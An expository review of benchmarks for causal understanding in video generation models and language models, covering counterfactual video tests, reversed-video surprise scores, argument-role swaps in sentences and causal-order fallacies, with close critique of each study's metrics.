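Many of the videos never reach the point where the change would matter, like the chain that always stops after the second domino. So although the low Effect scores show that these models can't yet replace a simulator, they are much weaker evidence that the models have learned the wrong causal dependencies, or none. A tester could investigate this by scoring only the pairs in which a model gets the original scene right, but few pairs would remain. The visible faults in What-If World's videos caused a similar problem.

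Some of the failures in the 84.4% are causal, though, because the second row includes events that happen without their cause. Objects moved without any visible reason in 51 of the 90 videos, sometimes alongside other faults. In HunyuanVideo's domino scenes, dominoes began to move before anything had touched them. This is a causal error because the model failed to make their motion depend on contact. The share of first failures clearly unrelated to causal dependence is closer to the 37% in which the scene itself lost consistency.

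The audit also covers only four of the 50 scenes, and 54 of its videos came from the fuller prompts, which the counterfactual evaluation doesn't use. The low numbers in the last three rows aren't a good sign, because every video failed at some stage, including the 14 that passed the first two.

### Changes of viewpoint, colour, object and scene

*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) focuses on whether video models cope with changes that shouldn't matter. Its 2,025 videos, made with the game engine Unreal Engine, show three simple events: an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one and reappears. The videos vary in viewpoint, the object's appearance, the kind of object and the scene.

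Only the first two are nuisance changes. Replacing a ball with a bottle also changes the object's mass and friction, and a new scene may have a higher edge to fall from. In those cases the motion should change.

CRONOS handles the problem of having a single correct run better than CausalCascade does. Each setup has three simulated versions, one each for a low, medium and high value of a hidden property: mass in collisions, elasticity in falls, and friction when the object passes behind another. The software compares the generated motion with all three and uses the best match.

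Begiristain and colleagues then score each generated video on five measures, which cover the stability of the background, the object's appearance, shape and motion, and the physical plausibility of the event. To see how much a change matters, they compare the scores of videos that differ only in that respect. They divide the average difference in scores by the average difference between videos made from the same input with different random seeds.

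Suppose a model generates the same collision with a red, a blue and a green ball, and one measure gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The three pairwise differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average about 0.133. If a new seed typically changes this measure by 0.2, the ratio is 0.133/0.2, or about 0.67, so changing the colour made less difference than running the model again with a new seed.

Begiristain and colleagues call this result "sensitivity", but it isn't sensitivity in the sense of an outcome that changes correctly with its cause. It measures how much the quality of the videos changes, so "quality shift" would be a clearer name. These are the quality shifts for collisions, for six of the models, each starting from a single image:

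| Model | New scene | New object | New appearance | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Super | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Wan2.2 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| MiniMax H3 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| MAGI-1 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.71 |

Four of the six models handle a new colour or texture fairly well, but a new viewpoint changes quality more than a new seed does for all of them. Begiristain and colleagues conclude that the models' predictions depend on the camera angle. That is plausible, but part of the effect could come from the measuring tools. For instance, software that reconstructs an object's shape may work better from some angles than others.

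Starting from five frames instead of one usually reduced the quality shift. The extra frames show the object's speed and direction.

The quality shift can't show whether a model changed the motion correctly. If a model replaces a light ball with a heavy one and gets both collisions right, the two videos get similar scores and the shift is small. But the shift is also small if the model gets both wrong to the same degree, for example by generating the same motion twice or nothing but grey blur. In practice, the models with the most successful videos generally had the smallest shifts, so the ranking doesn't simply favor models that are consistently bad.

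Because the divisor is an average over all the models, a shift below 1 means that a change has less effect than a new seed has on a typical model. A model that varies unusually little between seeds could have a shift below 1 and still react more to a colour change than to a new seed.

A video counts as a success only if it passes a threshold on all five measures and no object vanishes. MiniMax H3 had the highest success rate at 36%, followed by Cosmos3-Super at 30% when it started from five frames. The other models' rates were between 1% and 23%.

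Three people rated each of 540 videos from 1 to 5, with similar results. Wan2.2 averaged 4.15 for the appearance of objects but 2.33 for the plausibility of their motion. It averaged 2.68 for whether the event happened clearly and realistically, while every other model in the study scored below 2. The study doesn't include MiniMax H3 or Cosmos3-Super, which came out later.

These failures are striking because the prompts describe the event, such as an object reaching an edge and falling off. However, one prompt misleadingly has the object descend "vertically", whereas an object that rolls off a table falls in an arc. One of the judge's questions is about an arc-shaped path, and a single wrong answer halves the plausibility score, so this wording may explain some of the poor results on falls.

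Begiristain and colleagues also filmed real versions of the three events and found similar kinds of failure. They describe the gap between simulated and real scenes as small. That fits most individual measures, but MiniMax H3's success rate fell from 36% to 16%. The check used only 315 generated videos across all the models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Evidence from commercial models

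All nine models tested in CausalCascade are open, and some are small. CRONOS also leaves out closed systems such as Google's Veo, because outside researchers can't fix their settings and repeat the tests. So neither benchmark shows what the strongest closed systems can do. The gap between open and closed systems could be large, as it was in What-If World.

*PhyCoVE* partly fills this gap. It tests seven models that edit video, including the commercial systems Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0, and 508 of its 533 cases come from simulators. Its main score measures how far a model moves from the original outcome towards the correct new one. For a single quantity, such as where a ball ends up, the basic formula is:

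(generated value − original value) / (correct new value − original value)

If removing an obstacle should let a ball roll 10 cm further but it rolls only 2 cm further in the edited video, the score is 0.2. Copying the original video scores 0, which solves the problem that the copying rule exposed in CoPhy. As a check, *PhyCoVE* also scored re-encoded videos. Copies of the correct videos got 0.960, and copies of the originals got 0.004.

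The best model, MiniMax H3, averaged 0.134, or about one seventh of the correct change. When told to remove an object, most models did, but everything else carried on almost as before. In the simulated removals, six of the seven models scored at least 0.89 on the removed object and between −0.08 and 0.09 on the other objects. These stronger models make the same error as when a chain reaction continues across a gap. When the instruction changed a physical quantity, such as mass or friction, no model averaged more than 0.019.

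These results come from editing, where a model is given the original video and may tend to copy it. They don't show how the same companies' models would do when generating both videos from a first frame. The test also didn't include Veo and Grok Imagine, the two leaders in What-If World.

Simulated pairs can also serve as training data. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to remove objects using about 6,400 pairs of videos with and without the object. In one example, the model removes the middle blocks from a row of dominoes and correctly leaves the last one standing. A vision-language model first marks the areas that the removal should affect, so some of the causal reasoning happens outside the video model. In *PhyCoVE*, this system scored 0.297 on removals, below the 0.354 of Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0, and it too changed the other objects little.

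*VideoPhysEdit* (2026), by some of the *PhyCoVE* researchers, reconstructs the scene from the original video, simulates the change with a physics simulator and uses the resulting paths to guide a video model. On ten cases of simple rigid-body motion it scored 0.481, while none of the seven ordinary models exceeded 0.145. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a video model can draw much of the correct motion once something else has computed it. An exact path may also help far more than the verbal descriptions that barely helped Grok Imagine.

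## Scoring real and reversed video by the model's own surprise

In CausalCascade, many generated videos went wrong before the altered cause could make any difference. A tester can avoid this problem by giving the model two finished videos, one possible and one impossible, instead of having it generate one, and checking which is more probable under the model.

The design adapts the violation-of-expectation method, in which infants tend to look longer at impossible events. The model's prediction error, a number that researchers call "surprise", replaces looking time, as in the video test by Piloto and colleagues.

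### How a loss stands in for improbability

A video diffusion model learns by cleaning up noisy clips. During training, a program mixes random noise ε into a clip x, and the network tries to predict that noise. At noise level t, the noisy clip is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean clip) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The denoising loss is the squared error of the network's prediction ε_θ, averaged over noise levels and random draws of noise:

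L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The loss tends to be low for clips that resemble the training data. Apart from a constant, it is also an upper bound on −log p(x), which is large when the model gives the clip a low probability p(x):

−log p(x) ≤ L(x) + constant

Strictly, this holds only if the average weights the noise levels in a particular way, which the plain average above doesn't.

A bound can also put two clips in the wrong order. Suppose the bound is 10 for one clip and 11 for another, while the true values of −log p(x) are 9 and 8. The second clip has the higher loss even though it is more probable, so the loss is only a proxy for improbability.

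*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pairs of simulated videos. The videos in each pair share the same lighting, textures, shapes and camera angle, but one contains a single violation of physics, such as a ball that bounces too high or a shadow that disappears. The benchmark has 12 scenarios, covering solid objects, cloth, fluids and shadows. Both videos receive the same noise, and the model makes an error if its loss isn't higher for the impossible video. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

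The average error rates of the 12 models ranged from 43.6% for HunyuanVideo to 60.8% for AnimateDiff, an early model. Larger models generally did better, as did models that process more frames at once.

Some of the errors were systematic. In the waving-cloth scenario, eight of the 12 models, including HunyuanVideo, gave the impossible video the lower loss in more than 75% of comparisons. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion is sometimes easier to model than real motion. If so, the loss partly measures how complex a video is, and a matched pair controls for this only if the two motions are equally complex.

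People also rated the physics of 120 generated videos from each model. Kendall's τ between their ranking of the models and the one from *LikePhys* was 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed. VideoPhy, an existing automatic evaluator that scores the generated videos themselves, reached 0.39, so using the loss gave only a small advantage.

### Infants and reversed bricks

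Impossible videos usually have to come from a simulator, but anyone can reverse a real video. The idea of using reversal to study causal perception comes from Leslie and Keeble's experiment with colliding bricks. One group of 6-month-olds saw a red brick set a green one moving on contact. A second group saw a version with a half-second pause before the green brick moved, which removes the impression of a push. Each group watched its film repeatedly until the infants lost interest, then saw it in reverse.

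Reversal changed the order and direction of the motion for both groups. It also exchanged the causal roles, but only in the first group's film, where the green brick now pushed the red one. Infants in that group looked longer at the reversed film than those in the second group did. This comparison is informative because a reaction to reversed motion alone should have been equally strong in both groups.

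The lecture notes *Detecting Launching* set out the same reasoning but express doubt that infants perceive causes. The result shows that infants distinguish the two kinds of sequence, but not that they experience one brick as pushing another.

### YoCausal's two indices

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, adapted the experiment for 13 open video diffusion models. They took 1,232 real clips from existing collections: 500 of everyday events, 132 of physics demonstrations, 400 of human actions and 200 of animals. Each clip lasts three to five seconds.

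A program reverses every clip and adds identical noise to the forward and reversed versions at ten noise levels. It then averages the model's loss over those levels. The Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the share of clips for which the reversed version has the higher loss:

RSI = share of clips with L(reversed) > L(forward)

Xie and colleagues calculate this share for each of the four kinds of footage and average the results, so the 132 physics clips count as much as the 500 everyday ones.

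A high RSI could come from recognising the direction of time without recognising causes. Xie and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, sort the clips by whether one event visibly causes another. A hammer shattering a vase counts as causal, while a car cruising along a motorway doesn't. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) is the difference between the two groups:

CCI = RSI(causal clips) − RSI(non-causal clips)

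Suppose there are 100 clips of each kind. These invented models show how the indices behave:

| Invented model | Causal clips right | Non-causal clips right | RSI | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 55% | +10 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70% | 0 |
| C | 45 | 35 | 40% | +10 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |

The index was designed to detect models like A. Model C gets the same CCI although it does worse than guessing on both kinds of clip, and model D gets 0 although it never makes a mistake. Xie and colleagues recognise part of this problem and advise against trusting a high CCI when the RSI is low. They also combine the two by adding each model's rank on RSI to its rank on CCI. But a model that could always tell which way time runs would still score 0 on the CCI.

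### Scores near chance, and some far below it

These are the real results for six of the models and for people:

| | Causal clips | Non-causal clips | RSI | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.0% | 58.2% | 58.9% | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 54.7% | 59.0% | 56.5% | −4.3 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 55.7% | 50.2% | 54.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 54.8% | 48.9% | 53.2% | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 51.2% | 51.4% | 52.1% | −0.3 |
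| Wan2.1-1.3B | 46.9% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 5.4 |
| People | 85.1% | 76.4% | 79.1% | 8.7 |

The two LTX-Video models have the highest RSI of the 13 models but rank only eighth and eleventh on CCI. Xie and colleagues conclude that perceiving the direction of time is not the same as understanding causality. The models do rank differently on the two scores, but the differences in CCI are small. If the clips split evenly between causal and non-causal, the standard error from sampling alone would be about 3 points, so even the best model's CCI would be only about two standard errors above zero.

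A high CCI often comes from poor results on the non-causal clips. Five of the six models with the highest CCIs scored below 50% on those clips. Wan2.1-1.3B ranks third on CCI because, like the invented model C, it did badly on causal clips and even worse on non-causal ones.

Negative values are also hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues attribute them to models that score reversed causal and non-causal clips as equally abnormal, but that would produce a CCI of zero.

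The effects are much larger within individual categories than in the averages. HunyuanVideo identified the forward version in 86.5% of the clips of human actions, compared with 76.0% for people, but in only 25.8% of the clips of everyday events. Eleven of the 13 models scored below 38% on everyday events, whereas random guessing on 500 clips would almost always score between 45% and 55%. These models distinguish the two directions, but they usually give the reversed clip of an everyday event the lower loss.

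Xie and colleagues attribute scores below 50% to the models having learned how neighbouring frames fit together but not which way time runs. That would explain a score near 50% but not one near 26%, so something else about the reversed clips must make them easier to denoise. How each model compresses video may be involved, since the two LTX-Video models compress it most heavily and are the only ones above 50% on everyday events. Whatever the cause, an overall RSI near 50% can be the average of strong effects in opposite directions.

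Mismatched captions explain little of the RSI. Both versions of a clip come with the forward version's caption, so a reversed clip of someone opening a door would have the wrong description. When Xie and colleagues removed the captions for three models, RSI fell by only 1 to 2 points.

### A collision played backwards

Reversal is an asymmetry test that exchanges before and after. It is a good test of causal structure only if the reversed events break a causal rule, and many don't. In the two-ball example, a ball of mass 3 moving at speed 2 hits a resting ball of mass 1, and they leave at speeds of 1 and 3. In the reversed video, the light ball catches up with the heavy one at speed 3, hits it and stops, while the heavy ball speeds up from 1 to 2. The light ball now pushes the heavy one, but the formulas for an elastic collision allow this just as they allow the original.

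With equal masses, the reversed collision is the same kind of event in the opposite direction, so a model that had learned the mechanics perfectly could give both versions the same loss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with symmetrical events such as Newton's cradle, the toy in which swinging steel balls knock each other back and forth.

The reversed film in Leslie and Keeble's experiment also showed an ordinary event, one brick pushing another. Xie and colleagues present the experiment as a case of violated expectations, but Baillargeon classes it as a different method, habituation–dishabituation. In that method, infants react because an event differs from the one they have just watched many times, even if the new event is possible. The video models were not shown one event repeatedly beforehand, so the infant result gives no reason to expect a higher loss for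 a reversed push.

Reversal is easier to detect when energy is lost. In the less bouncy collision described earlier, the balls approach each other at a relative speed of 2 and separate at 1. In the reversed video, they approach at 1 and separate at 2, so they gain energy with no source for it. A model could detect this from the speeds alone, without representing which ball acted on which.

Time direction and causal direction are connected, though. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) summarises an argument by Janzing and colleagues (2016), who derive the thermodynamic direction of time from the independence of a system's starting state and the laws by which it changes. When a vase shatters, its starting state doesn't depend on the laws of motion. In the reversed video, every fragment has to start with exactly the speed and direction that will reassemble the vase, so the starting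 state appears to depend on those laws. Clips of breaking, spilling and burning therefore contain information about what causes what.

But a model can use that information without having learned the causes. Fragments never fly together in the training videos, so a model that has learned only which sequences are common would also give the reversed clip a high loss. Pearl calls this kind of knowledge association. Xie and colleagues say they are concerned with visible cause and effect rather than formal interventions, and their test includes none.

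The CCI is supposed to deal with this problem, but it compares different scenes. Leslie and Keeble used the same bricks and motions in both films and changed only the pause. In *YoCausal*, one group of clips shows hammers and vases and the other shows cars on motorways. Causal clips may contain more breaking, pouring and wiping, which look odd in reverse even without a grasp of causes.

Xie and colleagues ran two checks for simpler explanations based on motion:

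- The causal and non-causal clips contain almost the same amount of motion. The difference has an effect size of 0.057, where values under 0.2 usually count as negligible.
- They recalculated RSI on the 30% of clips in which the amount of motion follows the most similar course forwards and backwards. The scores stayed close to those for the full set.

These checks make it unlikely that the models rely only on the amount of movement at each moment, but they don't address whether the models rely on the kind of movement. A person walking backwards moves about as much as one walking forwards, and a vase reassembling itself moves as much as one falling apart.

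Sorting the clips also introduces some error. On 60 clips that people had chosen as clearly causal or clearly non-causal, Gemini's labels had an F1 score of 83%, where 100% would mean no mistakes. It probably does worse on the ambiguous clips in the full set.

### What the combined ranking agrees with

Xie and colleagues report that their combined ranking of the models correlates with the number of parameters at 0.69. Their main table labels this figure Kendall's τ and the appendix labels it r, but τ calculated from the published scores is about 0.53. On either measure, larger models tend to rank higher, with exceptions such as LTX-Video-2B, which comes third. The ranking has no correlation with the aesthetic quality of the videos, so models don't rank higher just for producing attractive ones.

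The ranking also agrees with the one from *LikePhys* (τ = 0.51, p = 0.047). This is moderate evidence that the two tests measure something in common, but it is based on about ten models. Both tests also use the denoising loss, so anything that distorts the loss similarly in both could contribute to the agreement.

The comparison with human judgement is the most relevant because it tests whether models with better scores generate better videos. Thirty people ranked videos from six models by how plausible their causes and effects were. The correlation with the benchmark's ranking was τ = 0.33, with a p-value of 0.47, so unrelated rankings of six models would agree or disagree at least this strongly almost half the time. This is weak evidence that the benchmark measures causal understanding, though Xie and colleagues treat it as confirmation.

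The match appears even weaker in the published scores, where only 8 of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order as in the human ranking, giving a τ of about 0.07. Human judges ranked HunyuanVideo first, although its CCI is slightly negative.

Xie and colleagues argue that people confuse visual quality with causal plausibility, which would hide some of the true agreement. They may be right, and that is a reason to run a better study, but this one still doesn't validate the benchmark. It doesn't show that the benchmark fails either, because six models are too few to show a moderate relationship reliably.

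### Sets of four

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses a design that avoids many of these problems. Its 1,416 videos, made with Unreal Engine, come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or has a brick in the way, and the ball either carries straight on or changes course. Physically, the ball can carry straight on only if the path is clear and change course only if the brick is there.

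A model that always gives one motion the lower loss would therefore get exactly half of the comparisons right. To do better, its prediction has to depend on the obstacle. Each set is thus a swap test that, unlike reversing a clip, checks whether the more probable outcome changes when the tester changes a single cause.

The sets cover four principles:

- Permanence: objects continue to exist when hidden.
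- Immutability: objects keep their shape and structure.
- Continuity: objects move along unbroken paths.
- Solidity: objects can't pass through each other.

For models that predict video, surprise is the error in predicting later frames from earlier ones. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which predicts an abstract summary of the missing video instead of its pixels, scored highest of the models on the main set at 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%. Even the 57.5% is somewhat inflated, because Bordes and colleagues tried most models with about a dozen settings and reported the best run.

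V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% (97 of 172 comparisons correct) on a separate held-out set, on which each model was run only once. Random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The models are from 2025, so the gap between them and people may have narrowed since.

An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original *IntPhys* benchmark, which used much simpler scenes, but only 53.8% on the new main set. Its high score on the original evidently depended on conditions missing from the more realistic scenes, such as plain backgrounds and objects that were hidden only briefly.

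Reversing a video nevertheless changes the internal summaries of both versions of V-JEPA substantially. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared several models' summaries of the same clips played forwards and backwards, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the summaries point in exactly the same direction. On one set of clips, the two V-JEPA versions scored about 0.4, while VideoPrism, which was trained by a different method, scored 0.85, meaning that reversal changed its summaries much less. So a model can be highly sensitive to the order of events and still do little better than chance at predicting whether a brick will stop a ball.

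## Sentences with agent and patient, or cause and effect, exchanged

A tester can exchange just the two participants in a sentence, whereas reversing a video changes every movement in it at once. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a model that represents only which words occur will treat them alike. Only the sentence structure shows who is the agent (the one who acts) and who is the patient (the one acted on).

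The passive tests whether a model gives the same interpretation when the nouns change order but the event doesn't. "The cat was chased by the dog" has the nouns in the swapped order but describes the original event. A model that always treats the first noun as the agent would get the swap right and the passive wrong.

A model could reject "The onion chopped the chef" just because people and animals usually act and vegetables don't. Sentences about two people or two animals rule out that explanation.

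### Surprisal on a swapped pair

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so testers can measure directly how unexpected a word is, whereas a video diffusion model's loss is only a proxy. The surprisal of a word w after a context c is

S(w | c) = −log₂ P(w | c)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. To score a swapped pair, the tester measures the verb in both versions and subtracts:

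surprisal effect = S(verb | implausible context) − S(verb | plausible context)

Suppose "served" has a probability of 1/8 after "which customer the waitress" and 1/64 after "which waitress the customer". The effect is 3 bits, which means the verb is eight times as likely in the plausible version. An effect near zero means the swap barely changed the prediction. The method works only when one direction is more likely than the other. It can't test "The lawyer saved the author", because authors may save lawyers just as often.

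Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, applied this measure to seven versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, all of which date from 2019 or earlier. They took their sentences from experiments on people's brain responses, with three kinds of change:

| Change | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the arguments | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
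| Replace an argument | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |
| Change the verb | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |

The models reacted least to the swaps. GPT-2 small did not react to them, although it reacted to new nouns. Changing the verb had by far the largest effect in every model.

However, the large effect of changing the verb is weak evidence about roles, because this comparison is between "devoured" and "devouring", which may differ in probability for many reasons. The other two comparisons measure the same verb in two contexts. The swap is the best test of structure because it is the only one of the three changes that adds no new word or word form.

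People also react weakly to swaps at first. The N400, an electrical brain response that reflects how strongly the context predicted a word, is about the same size for "served" in both versions, but people go on to understand who served whom. A small surprisal effect in a model therefore resembles an early stage of human reading and doesn't by itself show that the model has confused the roles.

### Information that is present but weakly used

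To find out whether the models had mixed up the nouns, Lee and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that set how much each word draws on the others. In GPT-2 small, they picked the head with the most attention from the verb to its subject. In the swap sentences, this head gave the subject an average weight of 0.53 and the object 0.18 or 0.19, regardless of which noun was in which position. They concluded that the model probably keeps track of the roles but makes little use of them when predicting the verb.

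This is plausible, but the attention test is weak. In "which customer the waitress served", the subject is also the noun closest to the verb. A head that attended to the closest noun would give the same result without tracking roles.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, avoided this problem by varying the grammar. They first compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with two others:

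- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same roles but different syntax.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same syntax but opposite roles.

For each sentence, the researchers recorded the model's activations at one token, either the full stop or, in BERT, a special token at the start that represents the whole sentence. They then measured how similar these activations were between sentences. In all four models (BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the original sentence was closer to the one with opposite roles than to the passive one. About 120 people who rated the similarity of such pairs judged the passive sentence to be closer.

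Overall similarity shows what dominates a representation, but a minority of the activations could still encode the roles. Denning and colleagues therefore trained probes, small models that predict a variable from a network's activations, to detect whether two sentences had the same roles. The sentences used 12 constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained each probe on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, so it couldn't succeed by relying on a cue that worked for only one kind of sentence.

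Most of these probes scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, scored from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were in the test. Attention heads did much better. In BERT, the only model whose heads Denning and colleagues tested, the best head reached 79%, and its accuracy barely changed as the two sentences became less grammatically similar. In most constructions, verbs attended more to the agent than to the patient wherever the agent appeared in the sentence, so closeness to the verb can't explain the difference.

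So BERT can extract the roles, but they have little influence on its summary of the sentence. RoBERTa shows a similar loss of information. Probes that Lee and colleagues trained to distinguish plausible from implausible verbs in swapped sentences reached about 90% in its later layers, then fell to about 70% at the end of the network. Neither result shows whether the models use the information. A probe can decode a variable that has no effect on the output, and an attention head can track roles even if later layers don't depend on that head.

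Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, estimated how much of this information comes from word prediction alone. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them on questions such as "Who took a walk?". The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For the largest model, with 57 million parameters outside its word embeddings, the scores were:

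| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Main network untrained | 26.1 |
| Main network trained on word prediction, then frozen | 44.7 |
| Whole model also trained on the questions | 65.8 |

Word prediction accounted for (44.7 − 26.1)/(65.8 − 26.1), or about 47%, of the total gain. But these were ordinary sentences, in which plausibility often indicates the answer, so reversed sentences would be a harder test.

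### Role reversals in newer models

Despite the older results, some current models can interpret simple reversed sentences correctly. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asked who did what. The models mostly answered correctly, partly because Emura and Sugawara included only models that got at least 70% of the implausible sentences right, and then dropped any construction on which a model scored below 80%.

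They then inserted sums between the words and asked the models to solve them as well. GPT-4o became less accurate on implausible sentences in four of the six constructions. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar but much smaller drop and stayed near 100% accuracy. The other four models got worse even when the prompt told them to ignore the sums, so the mere presence of the sums may have caused their drop.

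GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made most of their mistakes on sentences whose main words, read in order, suggest a sensible event. For example, without its small words, "The chef sent the friend to the gift" becomes "chef sent friend gift". This suggests that when the task was demanding, the models relied more on word order and plausibility than on the grammar that assigns the roles.

Complicated grammar has a similar effect. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, nested clauses inside one another, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". Half of their 360 sentences describe plausible events and half implausible ones. These are the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the easiest questions, which ask what somebody did or who did something to whom:

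| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that models shift from relying on structure to relying on plausibility as the nesting deepens. Plausibility probably explains much of the gap, but the two sets of sentences also use different words. The implausible ones contain strings such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which would be hard to parse whatever they meant. Swapping the roles while keeping the same words would show how much of the gap comes from plausibility. Reasoning before answering nearly closed the gap for Claude on these questions, but for Gemini and DeepSeek it helped more with the plausible sentences.

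Any general claim that language models can't tell who did what to whom is therefore out of date, at least for short sentences and direct questions. It's unclear whether the finding about surprisal still holds, because nobody seems to have repeated Lee and colleagues' comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, and a correct answer to a question doesn't show how much a swap changes the model's word-by-word predictions. Denning and colleagues also deliberately left out models with further training on human preferences, so their result may not apply to today's assistants.

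### Causes inferred from the order of events

Exchanging cause and effect is another asymmetry test, since "The storm caused the flood" and "The flood caused the storm" can't both be right. But the order in which a text mentions two events often doesn't matter. "The storm preceded the flood" and "The flood followed the storm" give the same information. A model's output should change when cause and effect are exchanged, but not when only the order of mention changes.

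Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested this with Llama 2 models. They fine-tuned the models on statements about invented events, such as "event1 preceded event2", so that the models couldn't fall back on memorised facts. They then measured which causal statement the model considered most likely: that X causes Y, that Y causes X, or that neither causes the other. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these are the shares of cases in which it chose "X causes Y":

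| Wording in training | Tested as "X causes Y" | Tested as "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model favoured whichever statement mentioned the events in the familiar order, regardless of its meaning. Larger models did the same. The scoring may encourage this result because it uses only the probability of the last event's number. A model that had learned only that "event2" tends to follow "event1" would get these scores without making any causal inference.

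Mixing the two wordings largely removed the habit, and even 10% of sentences in the other order helped. But the models then tended to commit the post hoc fallacy, inferring that X caused Y because X happened first. All three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, chose "X causes Y" more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and larger models did so more often.

That baseline is too low. A model that correctly ruled out a cause coming after its effect would have two options left, and if it guessed between them it would choose "X causes Y" half the time. The increase with size is better evidence of a fallacy, because larger models were not significantly better at ruling out the reverse direction. The 7-billion-parameter model also failed to infer causes from evidence that does support them. After training on statements such as "if X had not happened, Y would not have happened", it chose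 "X causes Y" only 28.7% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues reduced the fallacy by adding explicit statements to the training data, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs that these statements didn't cover, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". But in the world they used to generate the text, X did cause Y in every test pair. The order of events supports neither answer, and the test had no option for "can't tell". The fine-tuning made the model less likely to infer a cause, but there is no evidence that it learned to suspend judgement.

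*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem when the whole story was in the prompt. In one story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, which somebody had organised because of an art exhibition. The text states each cause but mentions the events in reverse order. GPT-4o did well on stories that began with the first cause and much worse on stories told backwards, where it often took the event mentioned earlier as the cause. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help. The stories weren't ambiguous, since researchers who read 100 of them recovered the right order in 98.

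GPT-4o did far better when asked to write out the whole causal graph. Answers that Yamin and colleagues read directly from the graph were as accurate for backward stories as for forward ones. But when they gave the model the story along with the graph it had written, the improvement disappeared. As with roles, the model could extract the structure but often didn't use it when answering.

These cause-and-effect results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also found that word order affected causal judgements, but it tested models of the same generation, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Newer reasoning models may do better, as Claude did with nested sentences, but this needs to be tested directly.

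### The direction of the training objective

If models lean so heavily on order, their training might seem to favour one direction. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues the opposite: the next-word objective is indifferent to direction, which may limit what models learn about causes. The argument starts from the rules of probability. A model can build up the probability of a two-word text from either end:

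P(w₁, w₂) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) = P(w₂) · P(w₁ | w₂)

The same holds for longer texts, so a perfect forward model and a perfect backward model would have the same total surprisal. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9. For 3 × 4 = 12, the surprisals in bits are:

| Direction | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Total |
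|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0 | 0 | 6.34 |
| Backward | 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.75 | 6.34 |

The totals agree (the individual figures are rounded), but the tasks are not equally difficult. The forward model has to multiply, while the backward model has to work out which digits could have produced 12. With large numbers, the backward task becomes factoring, which is much harder than multiplying.

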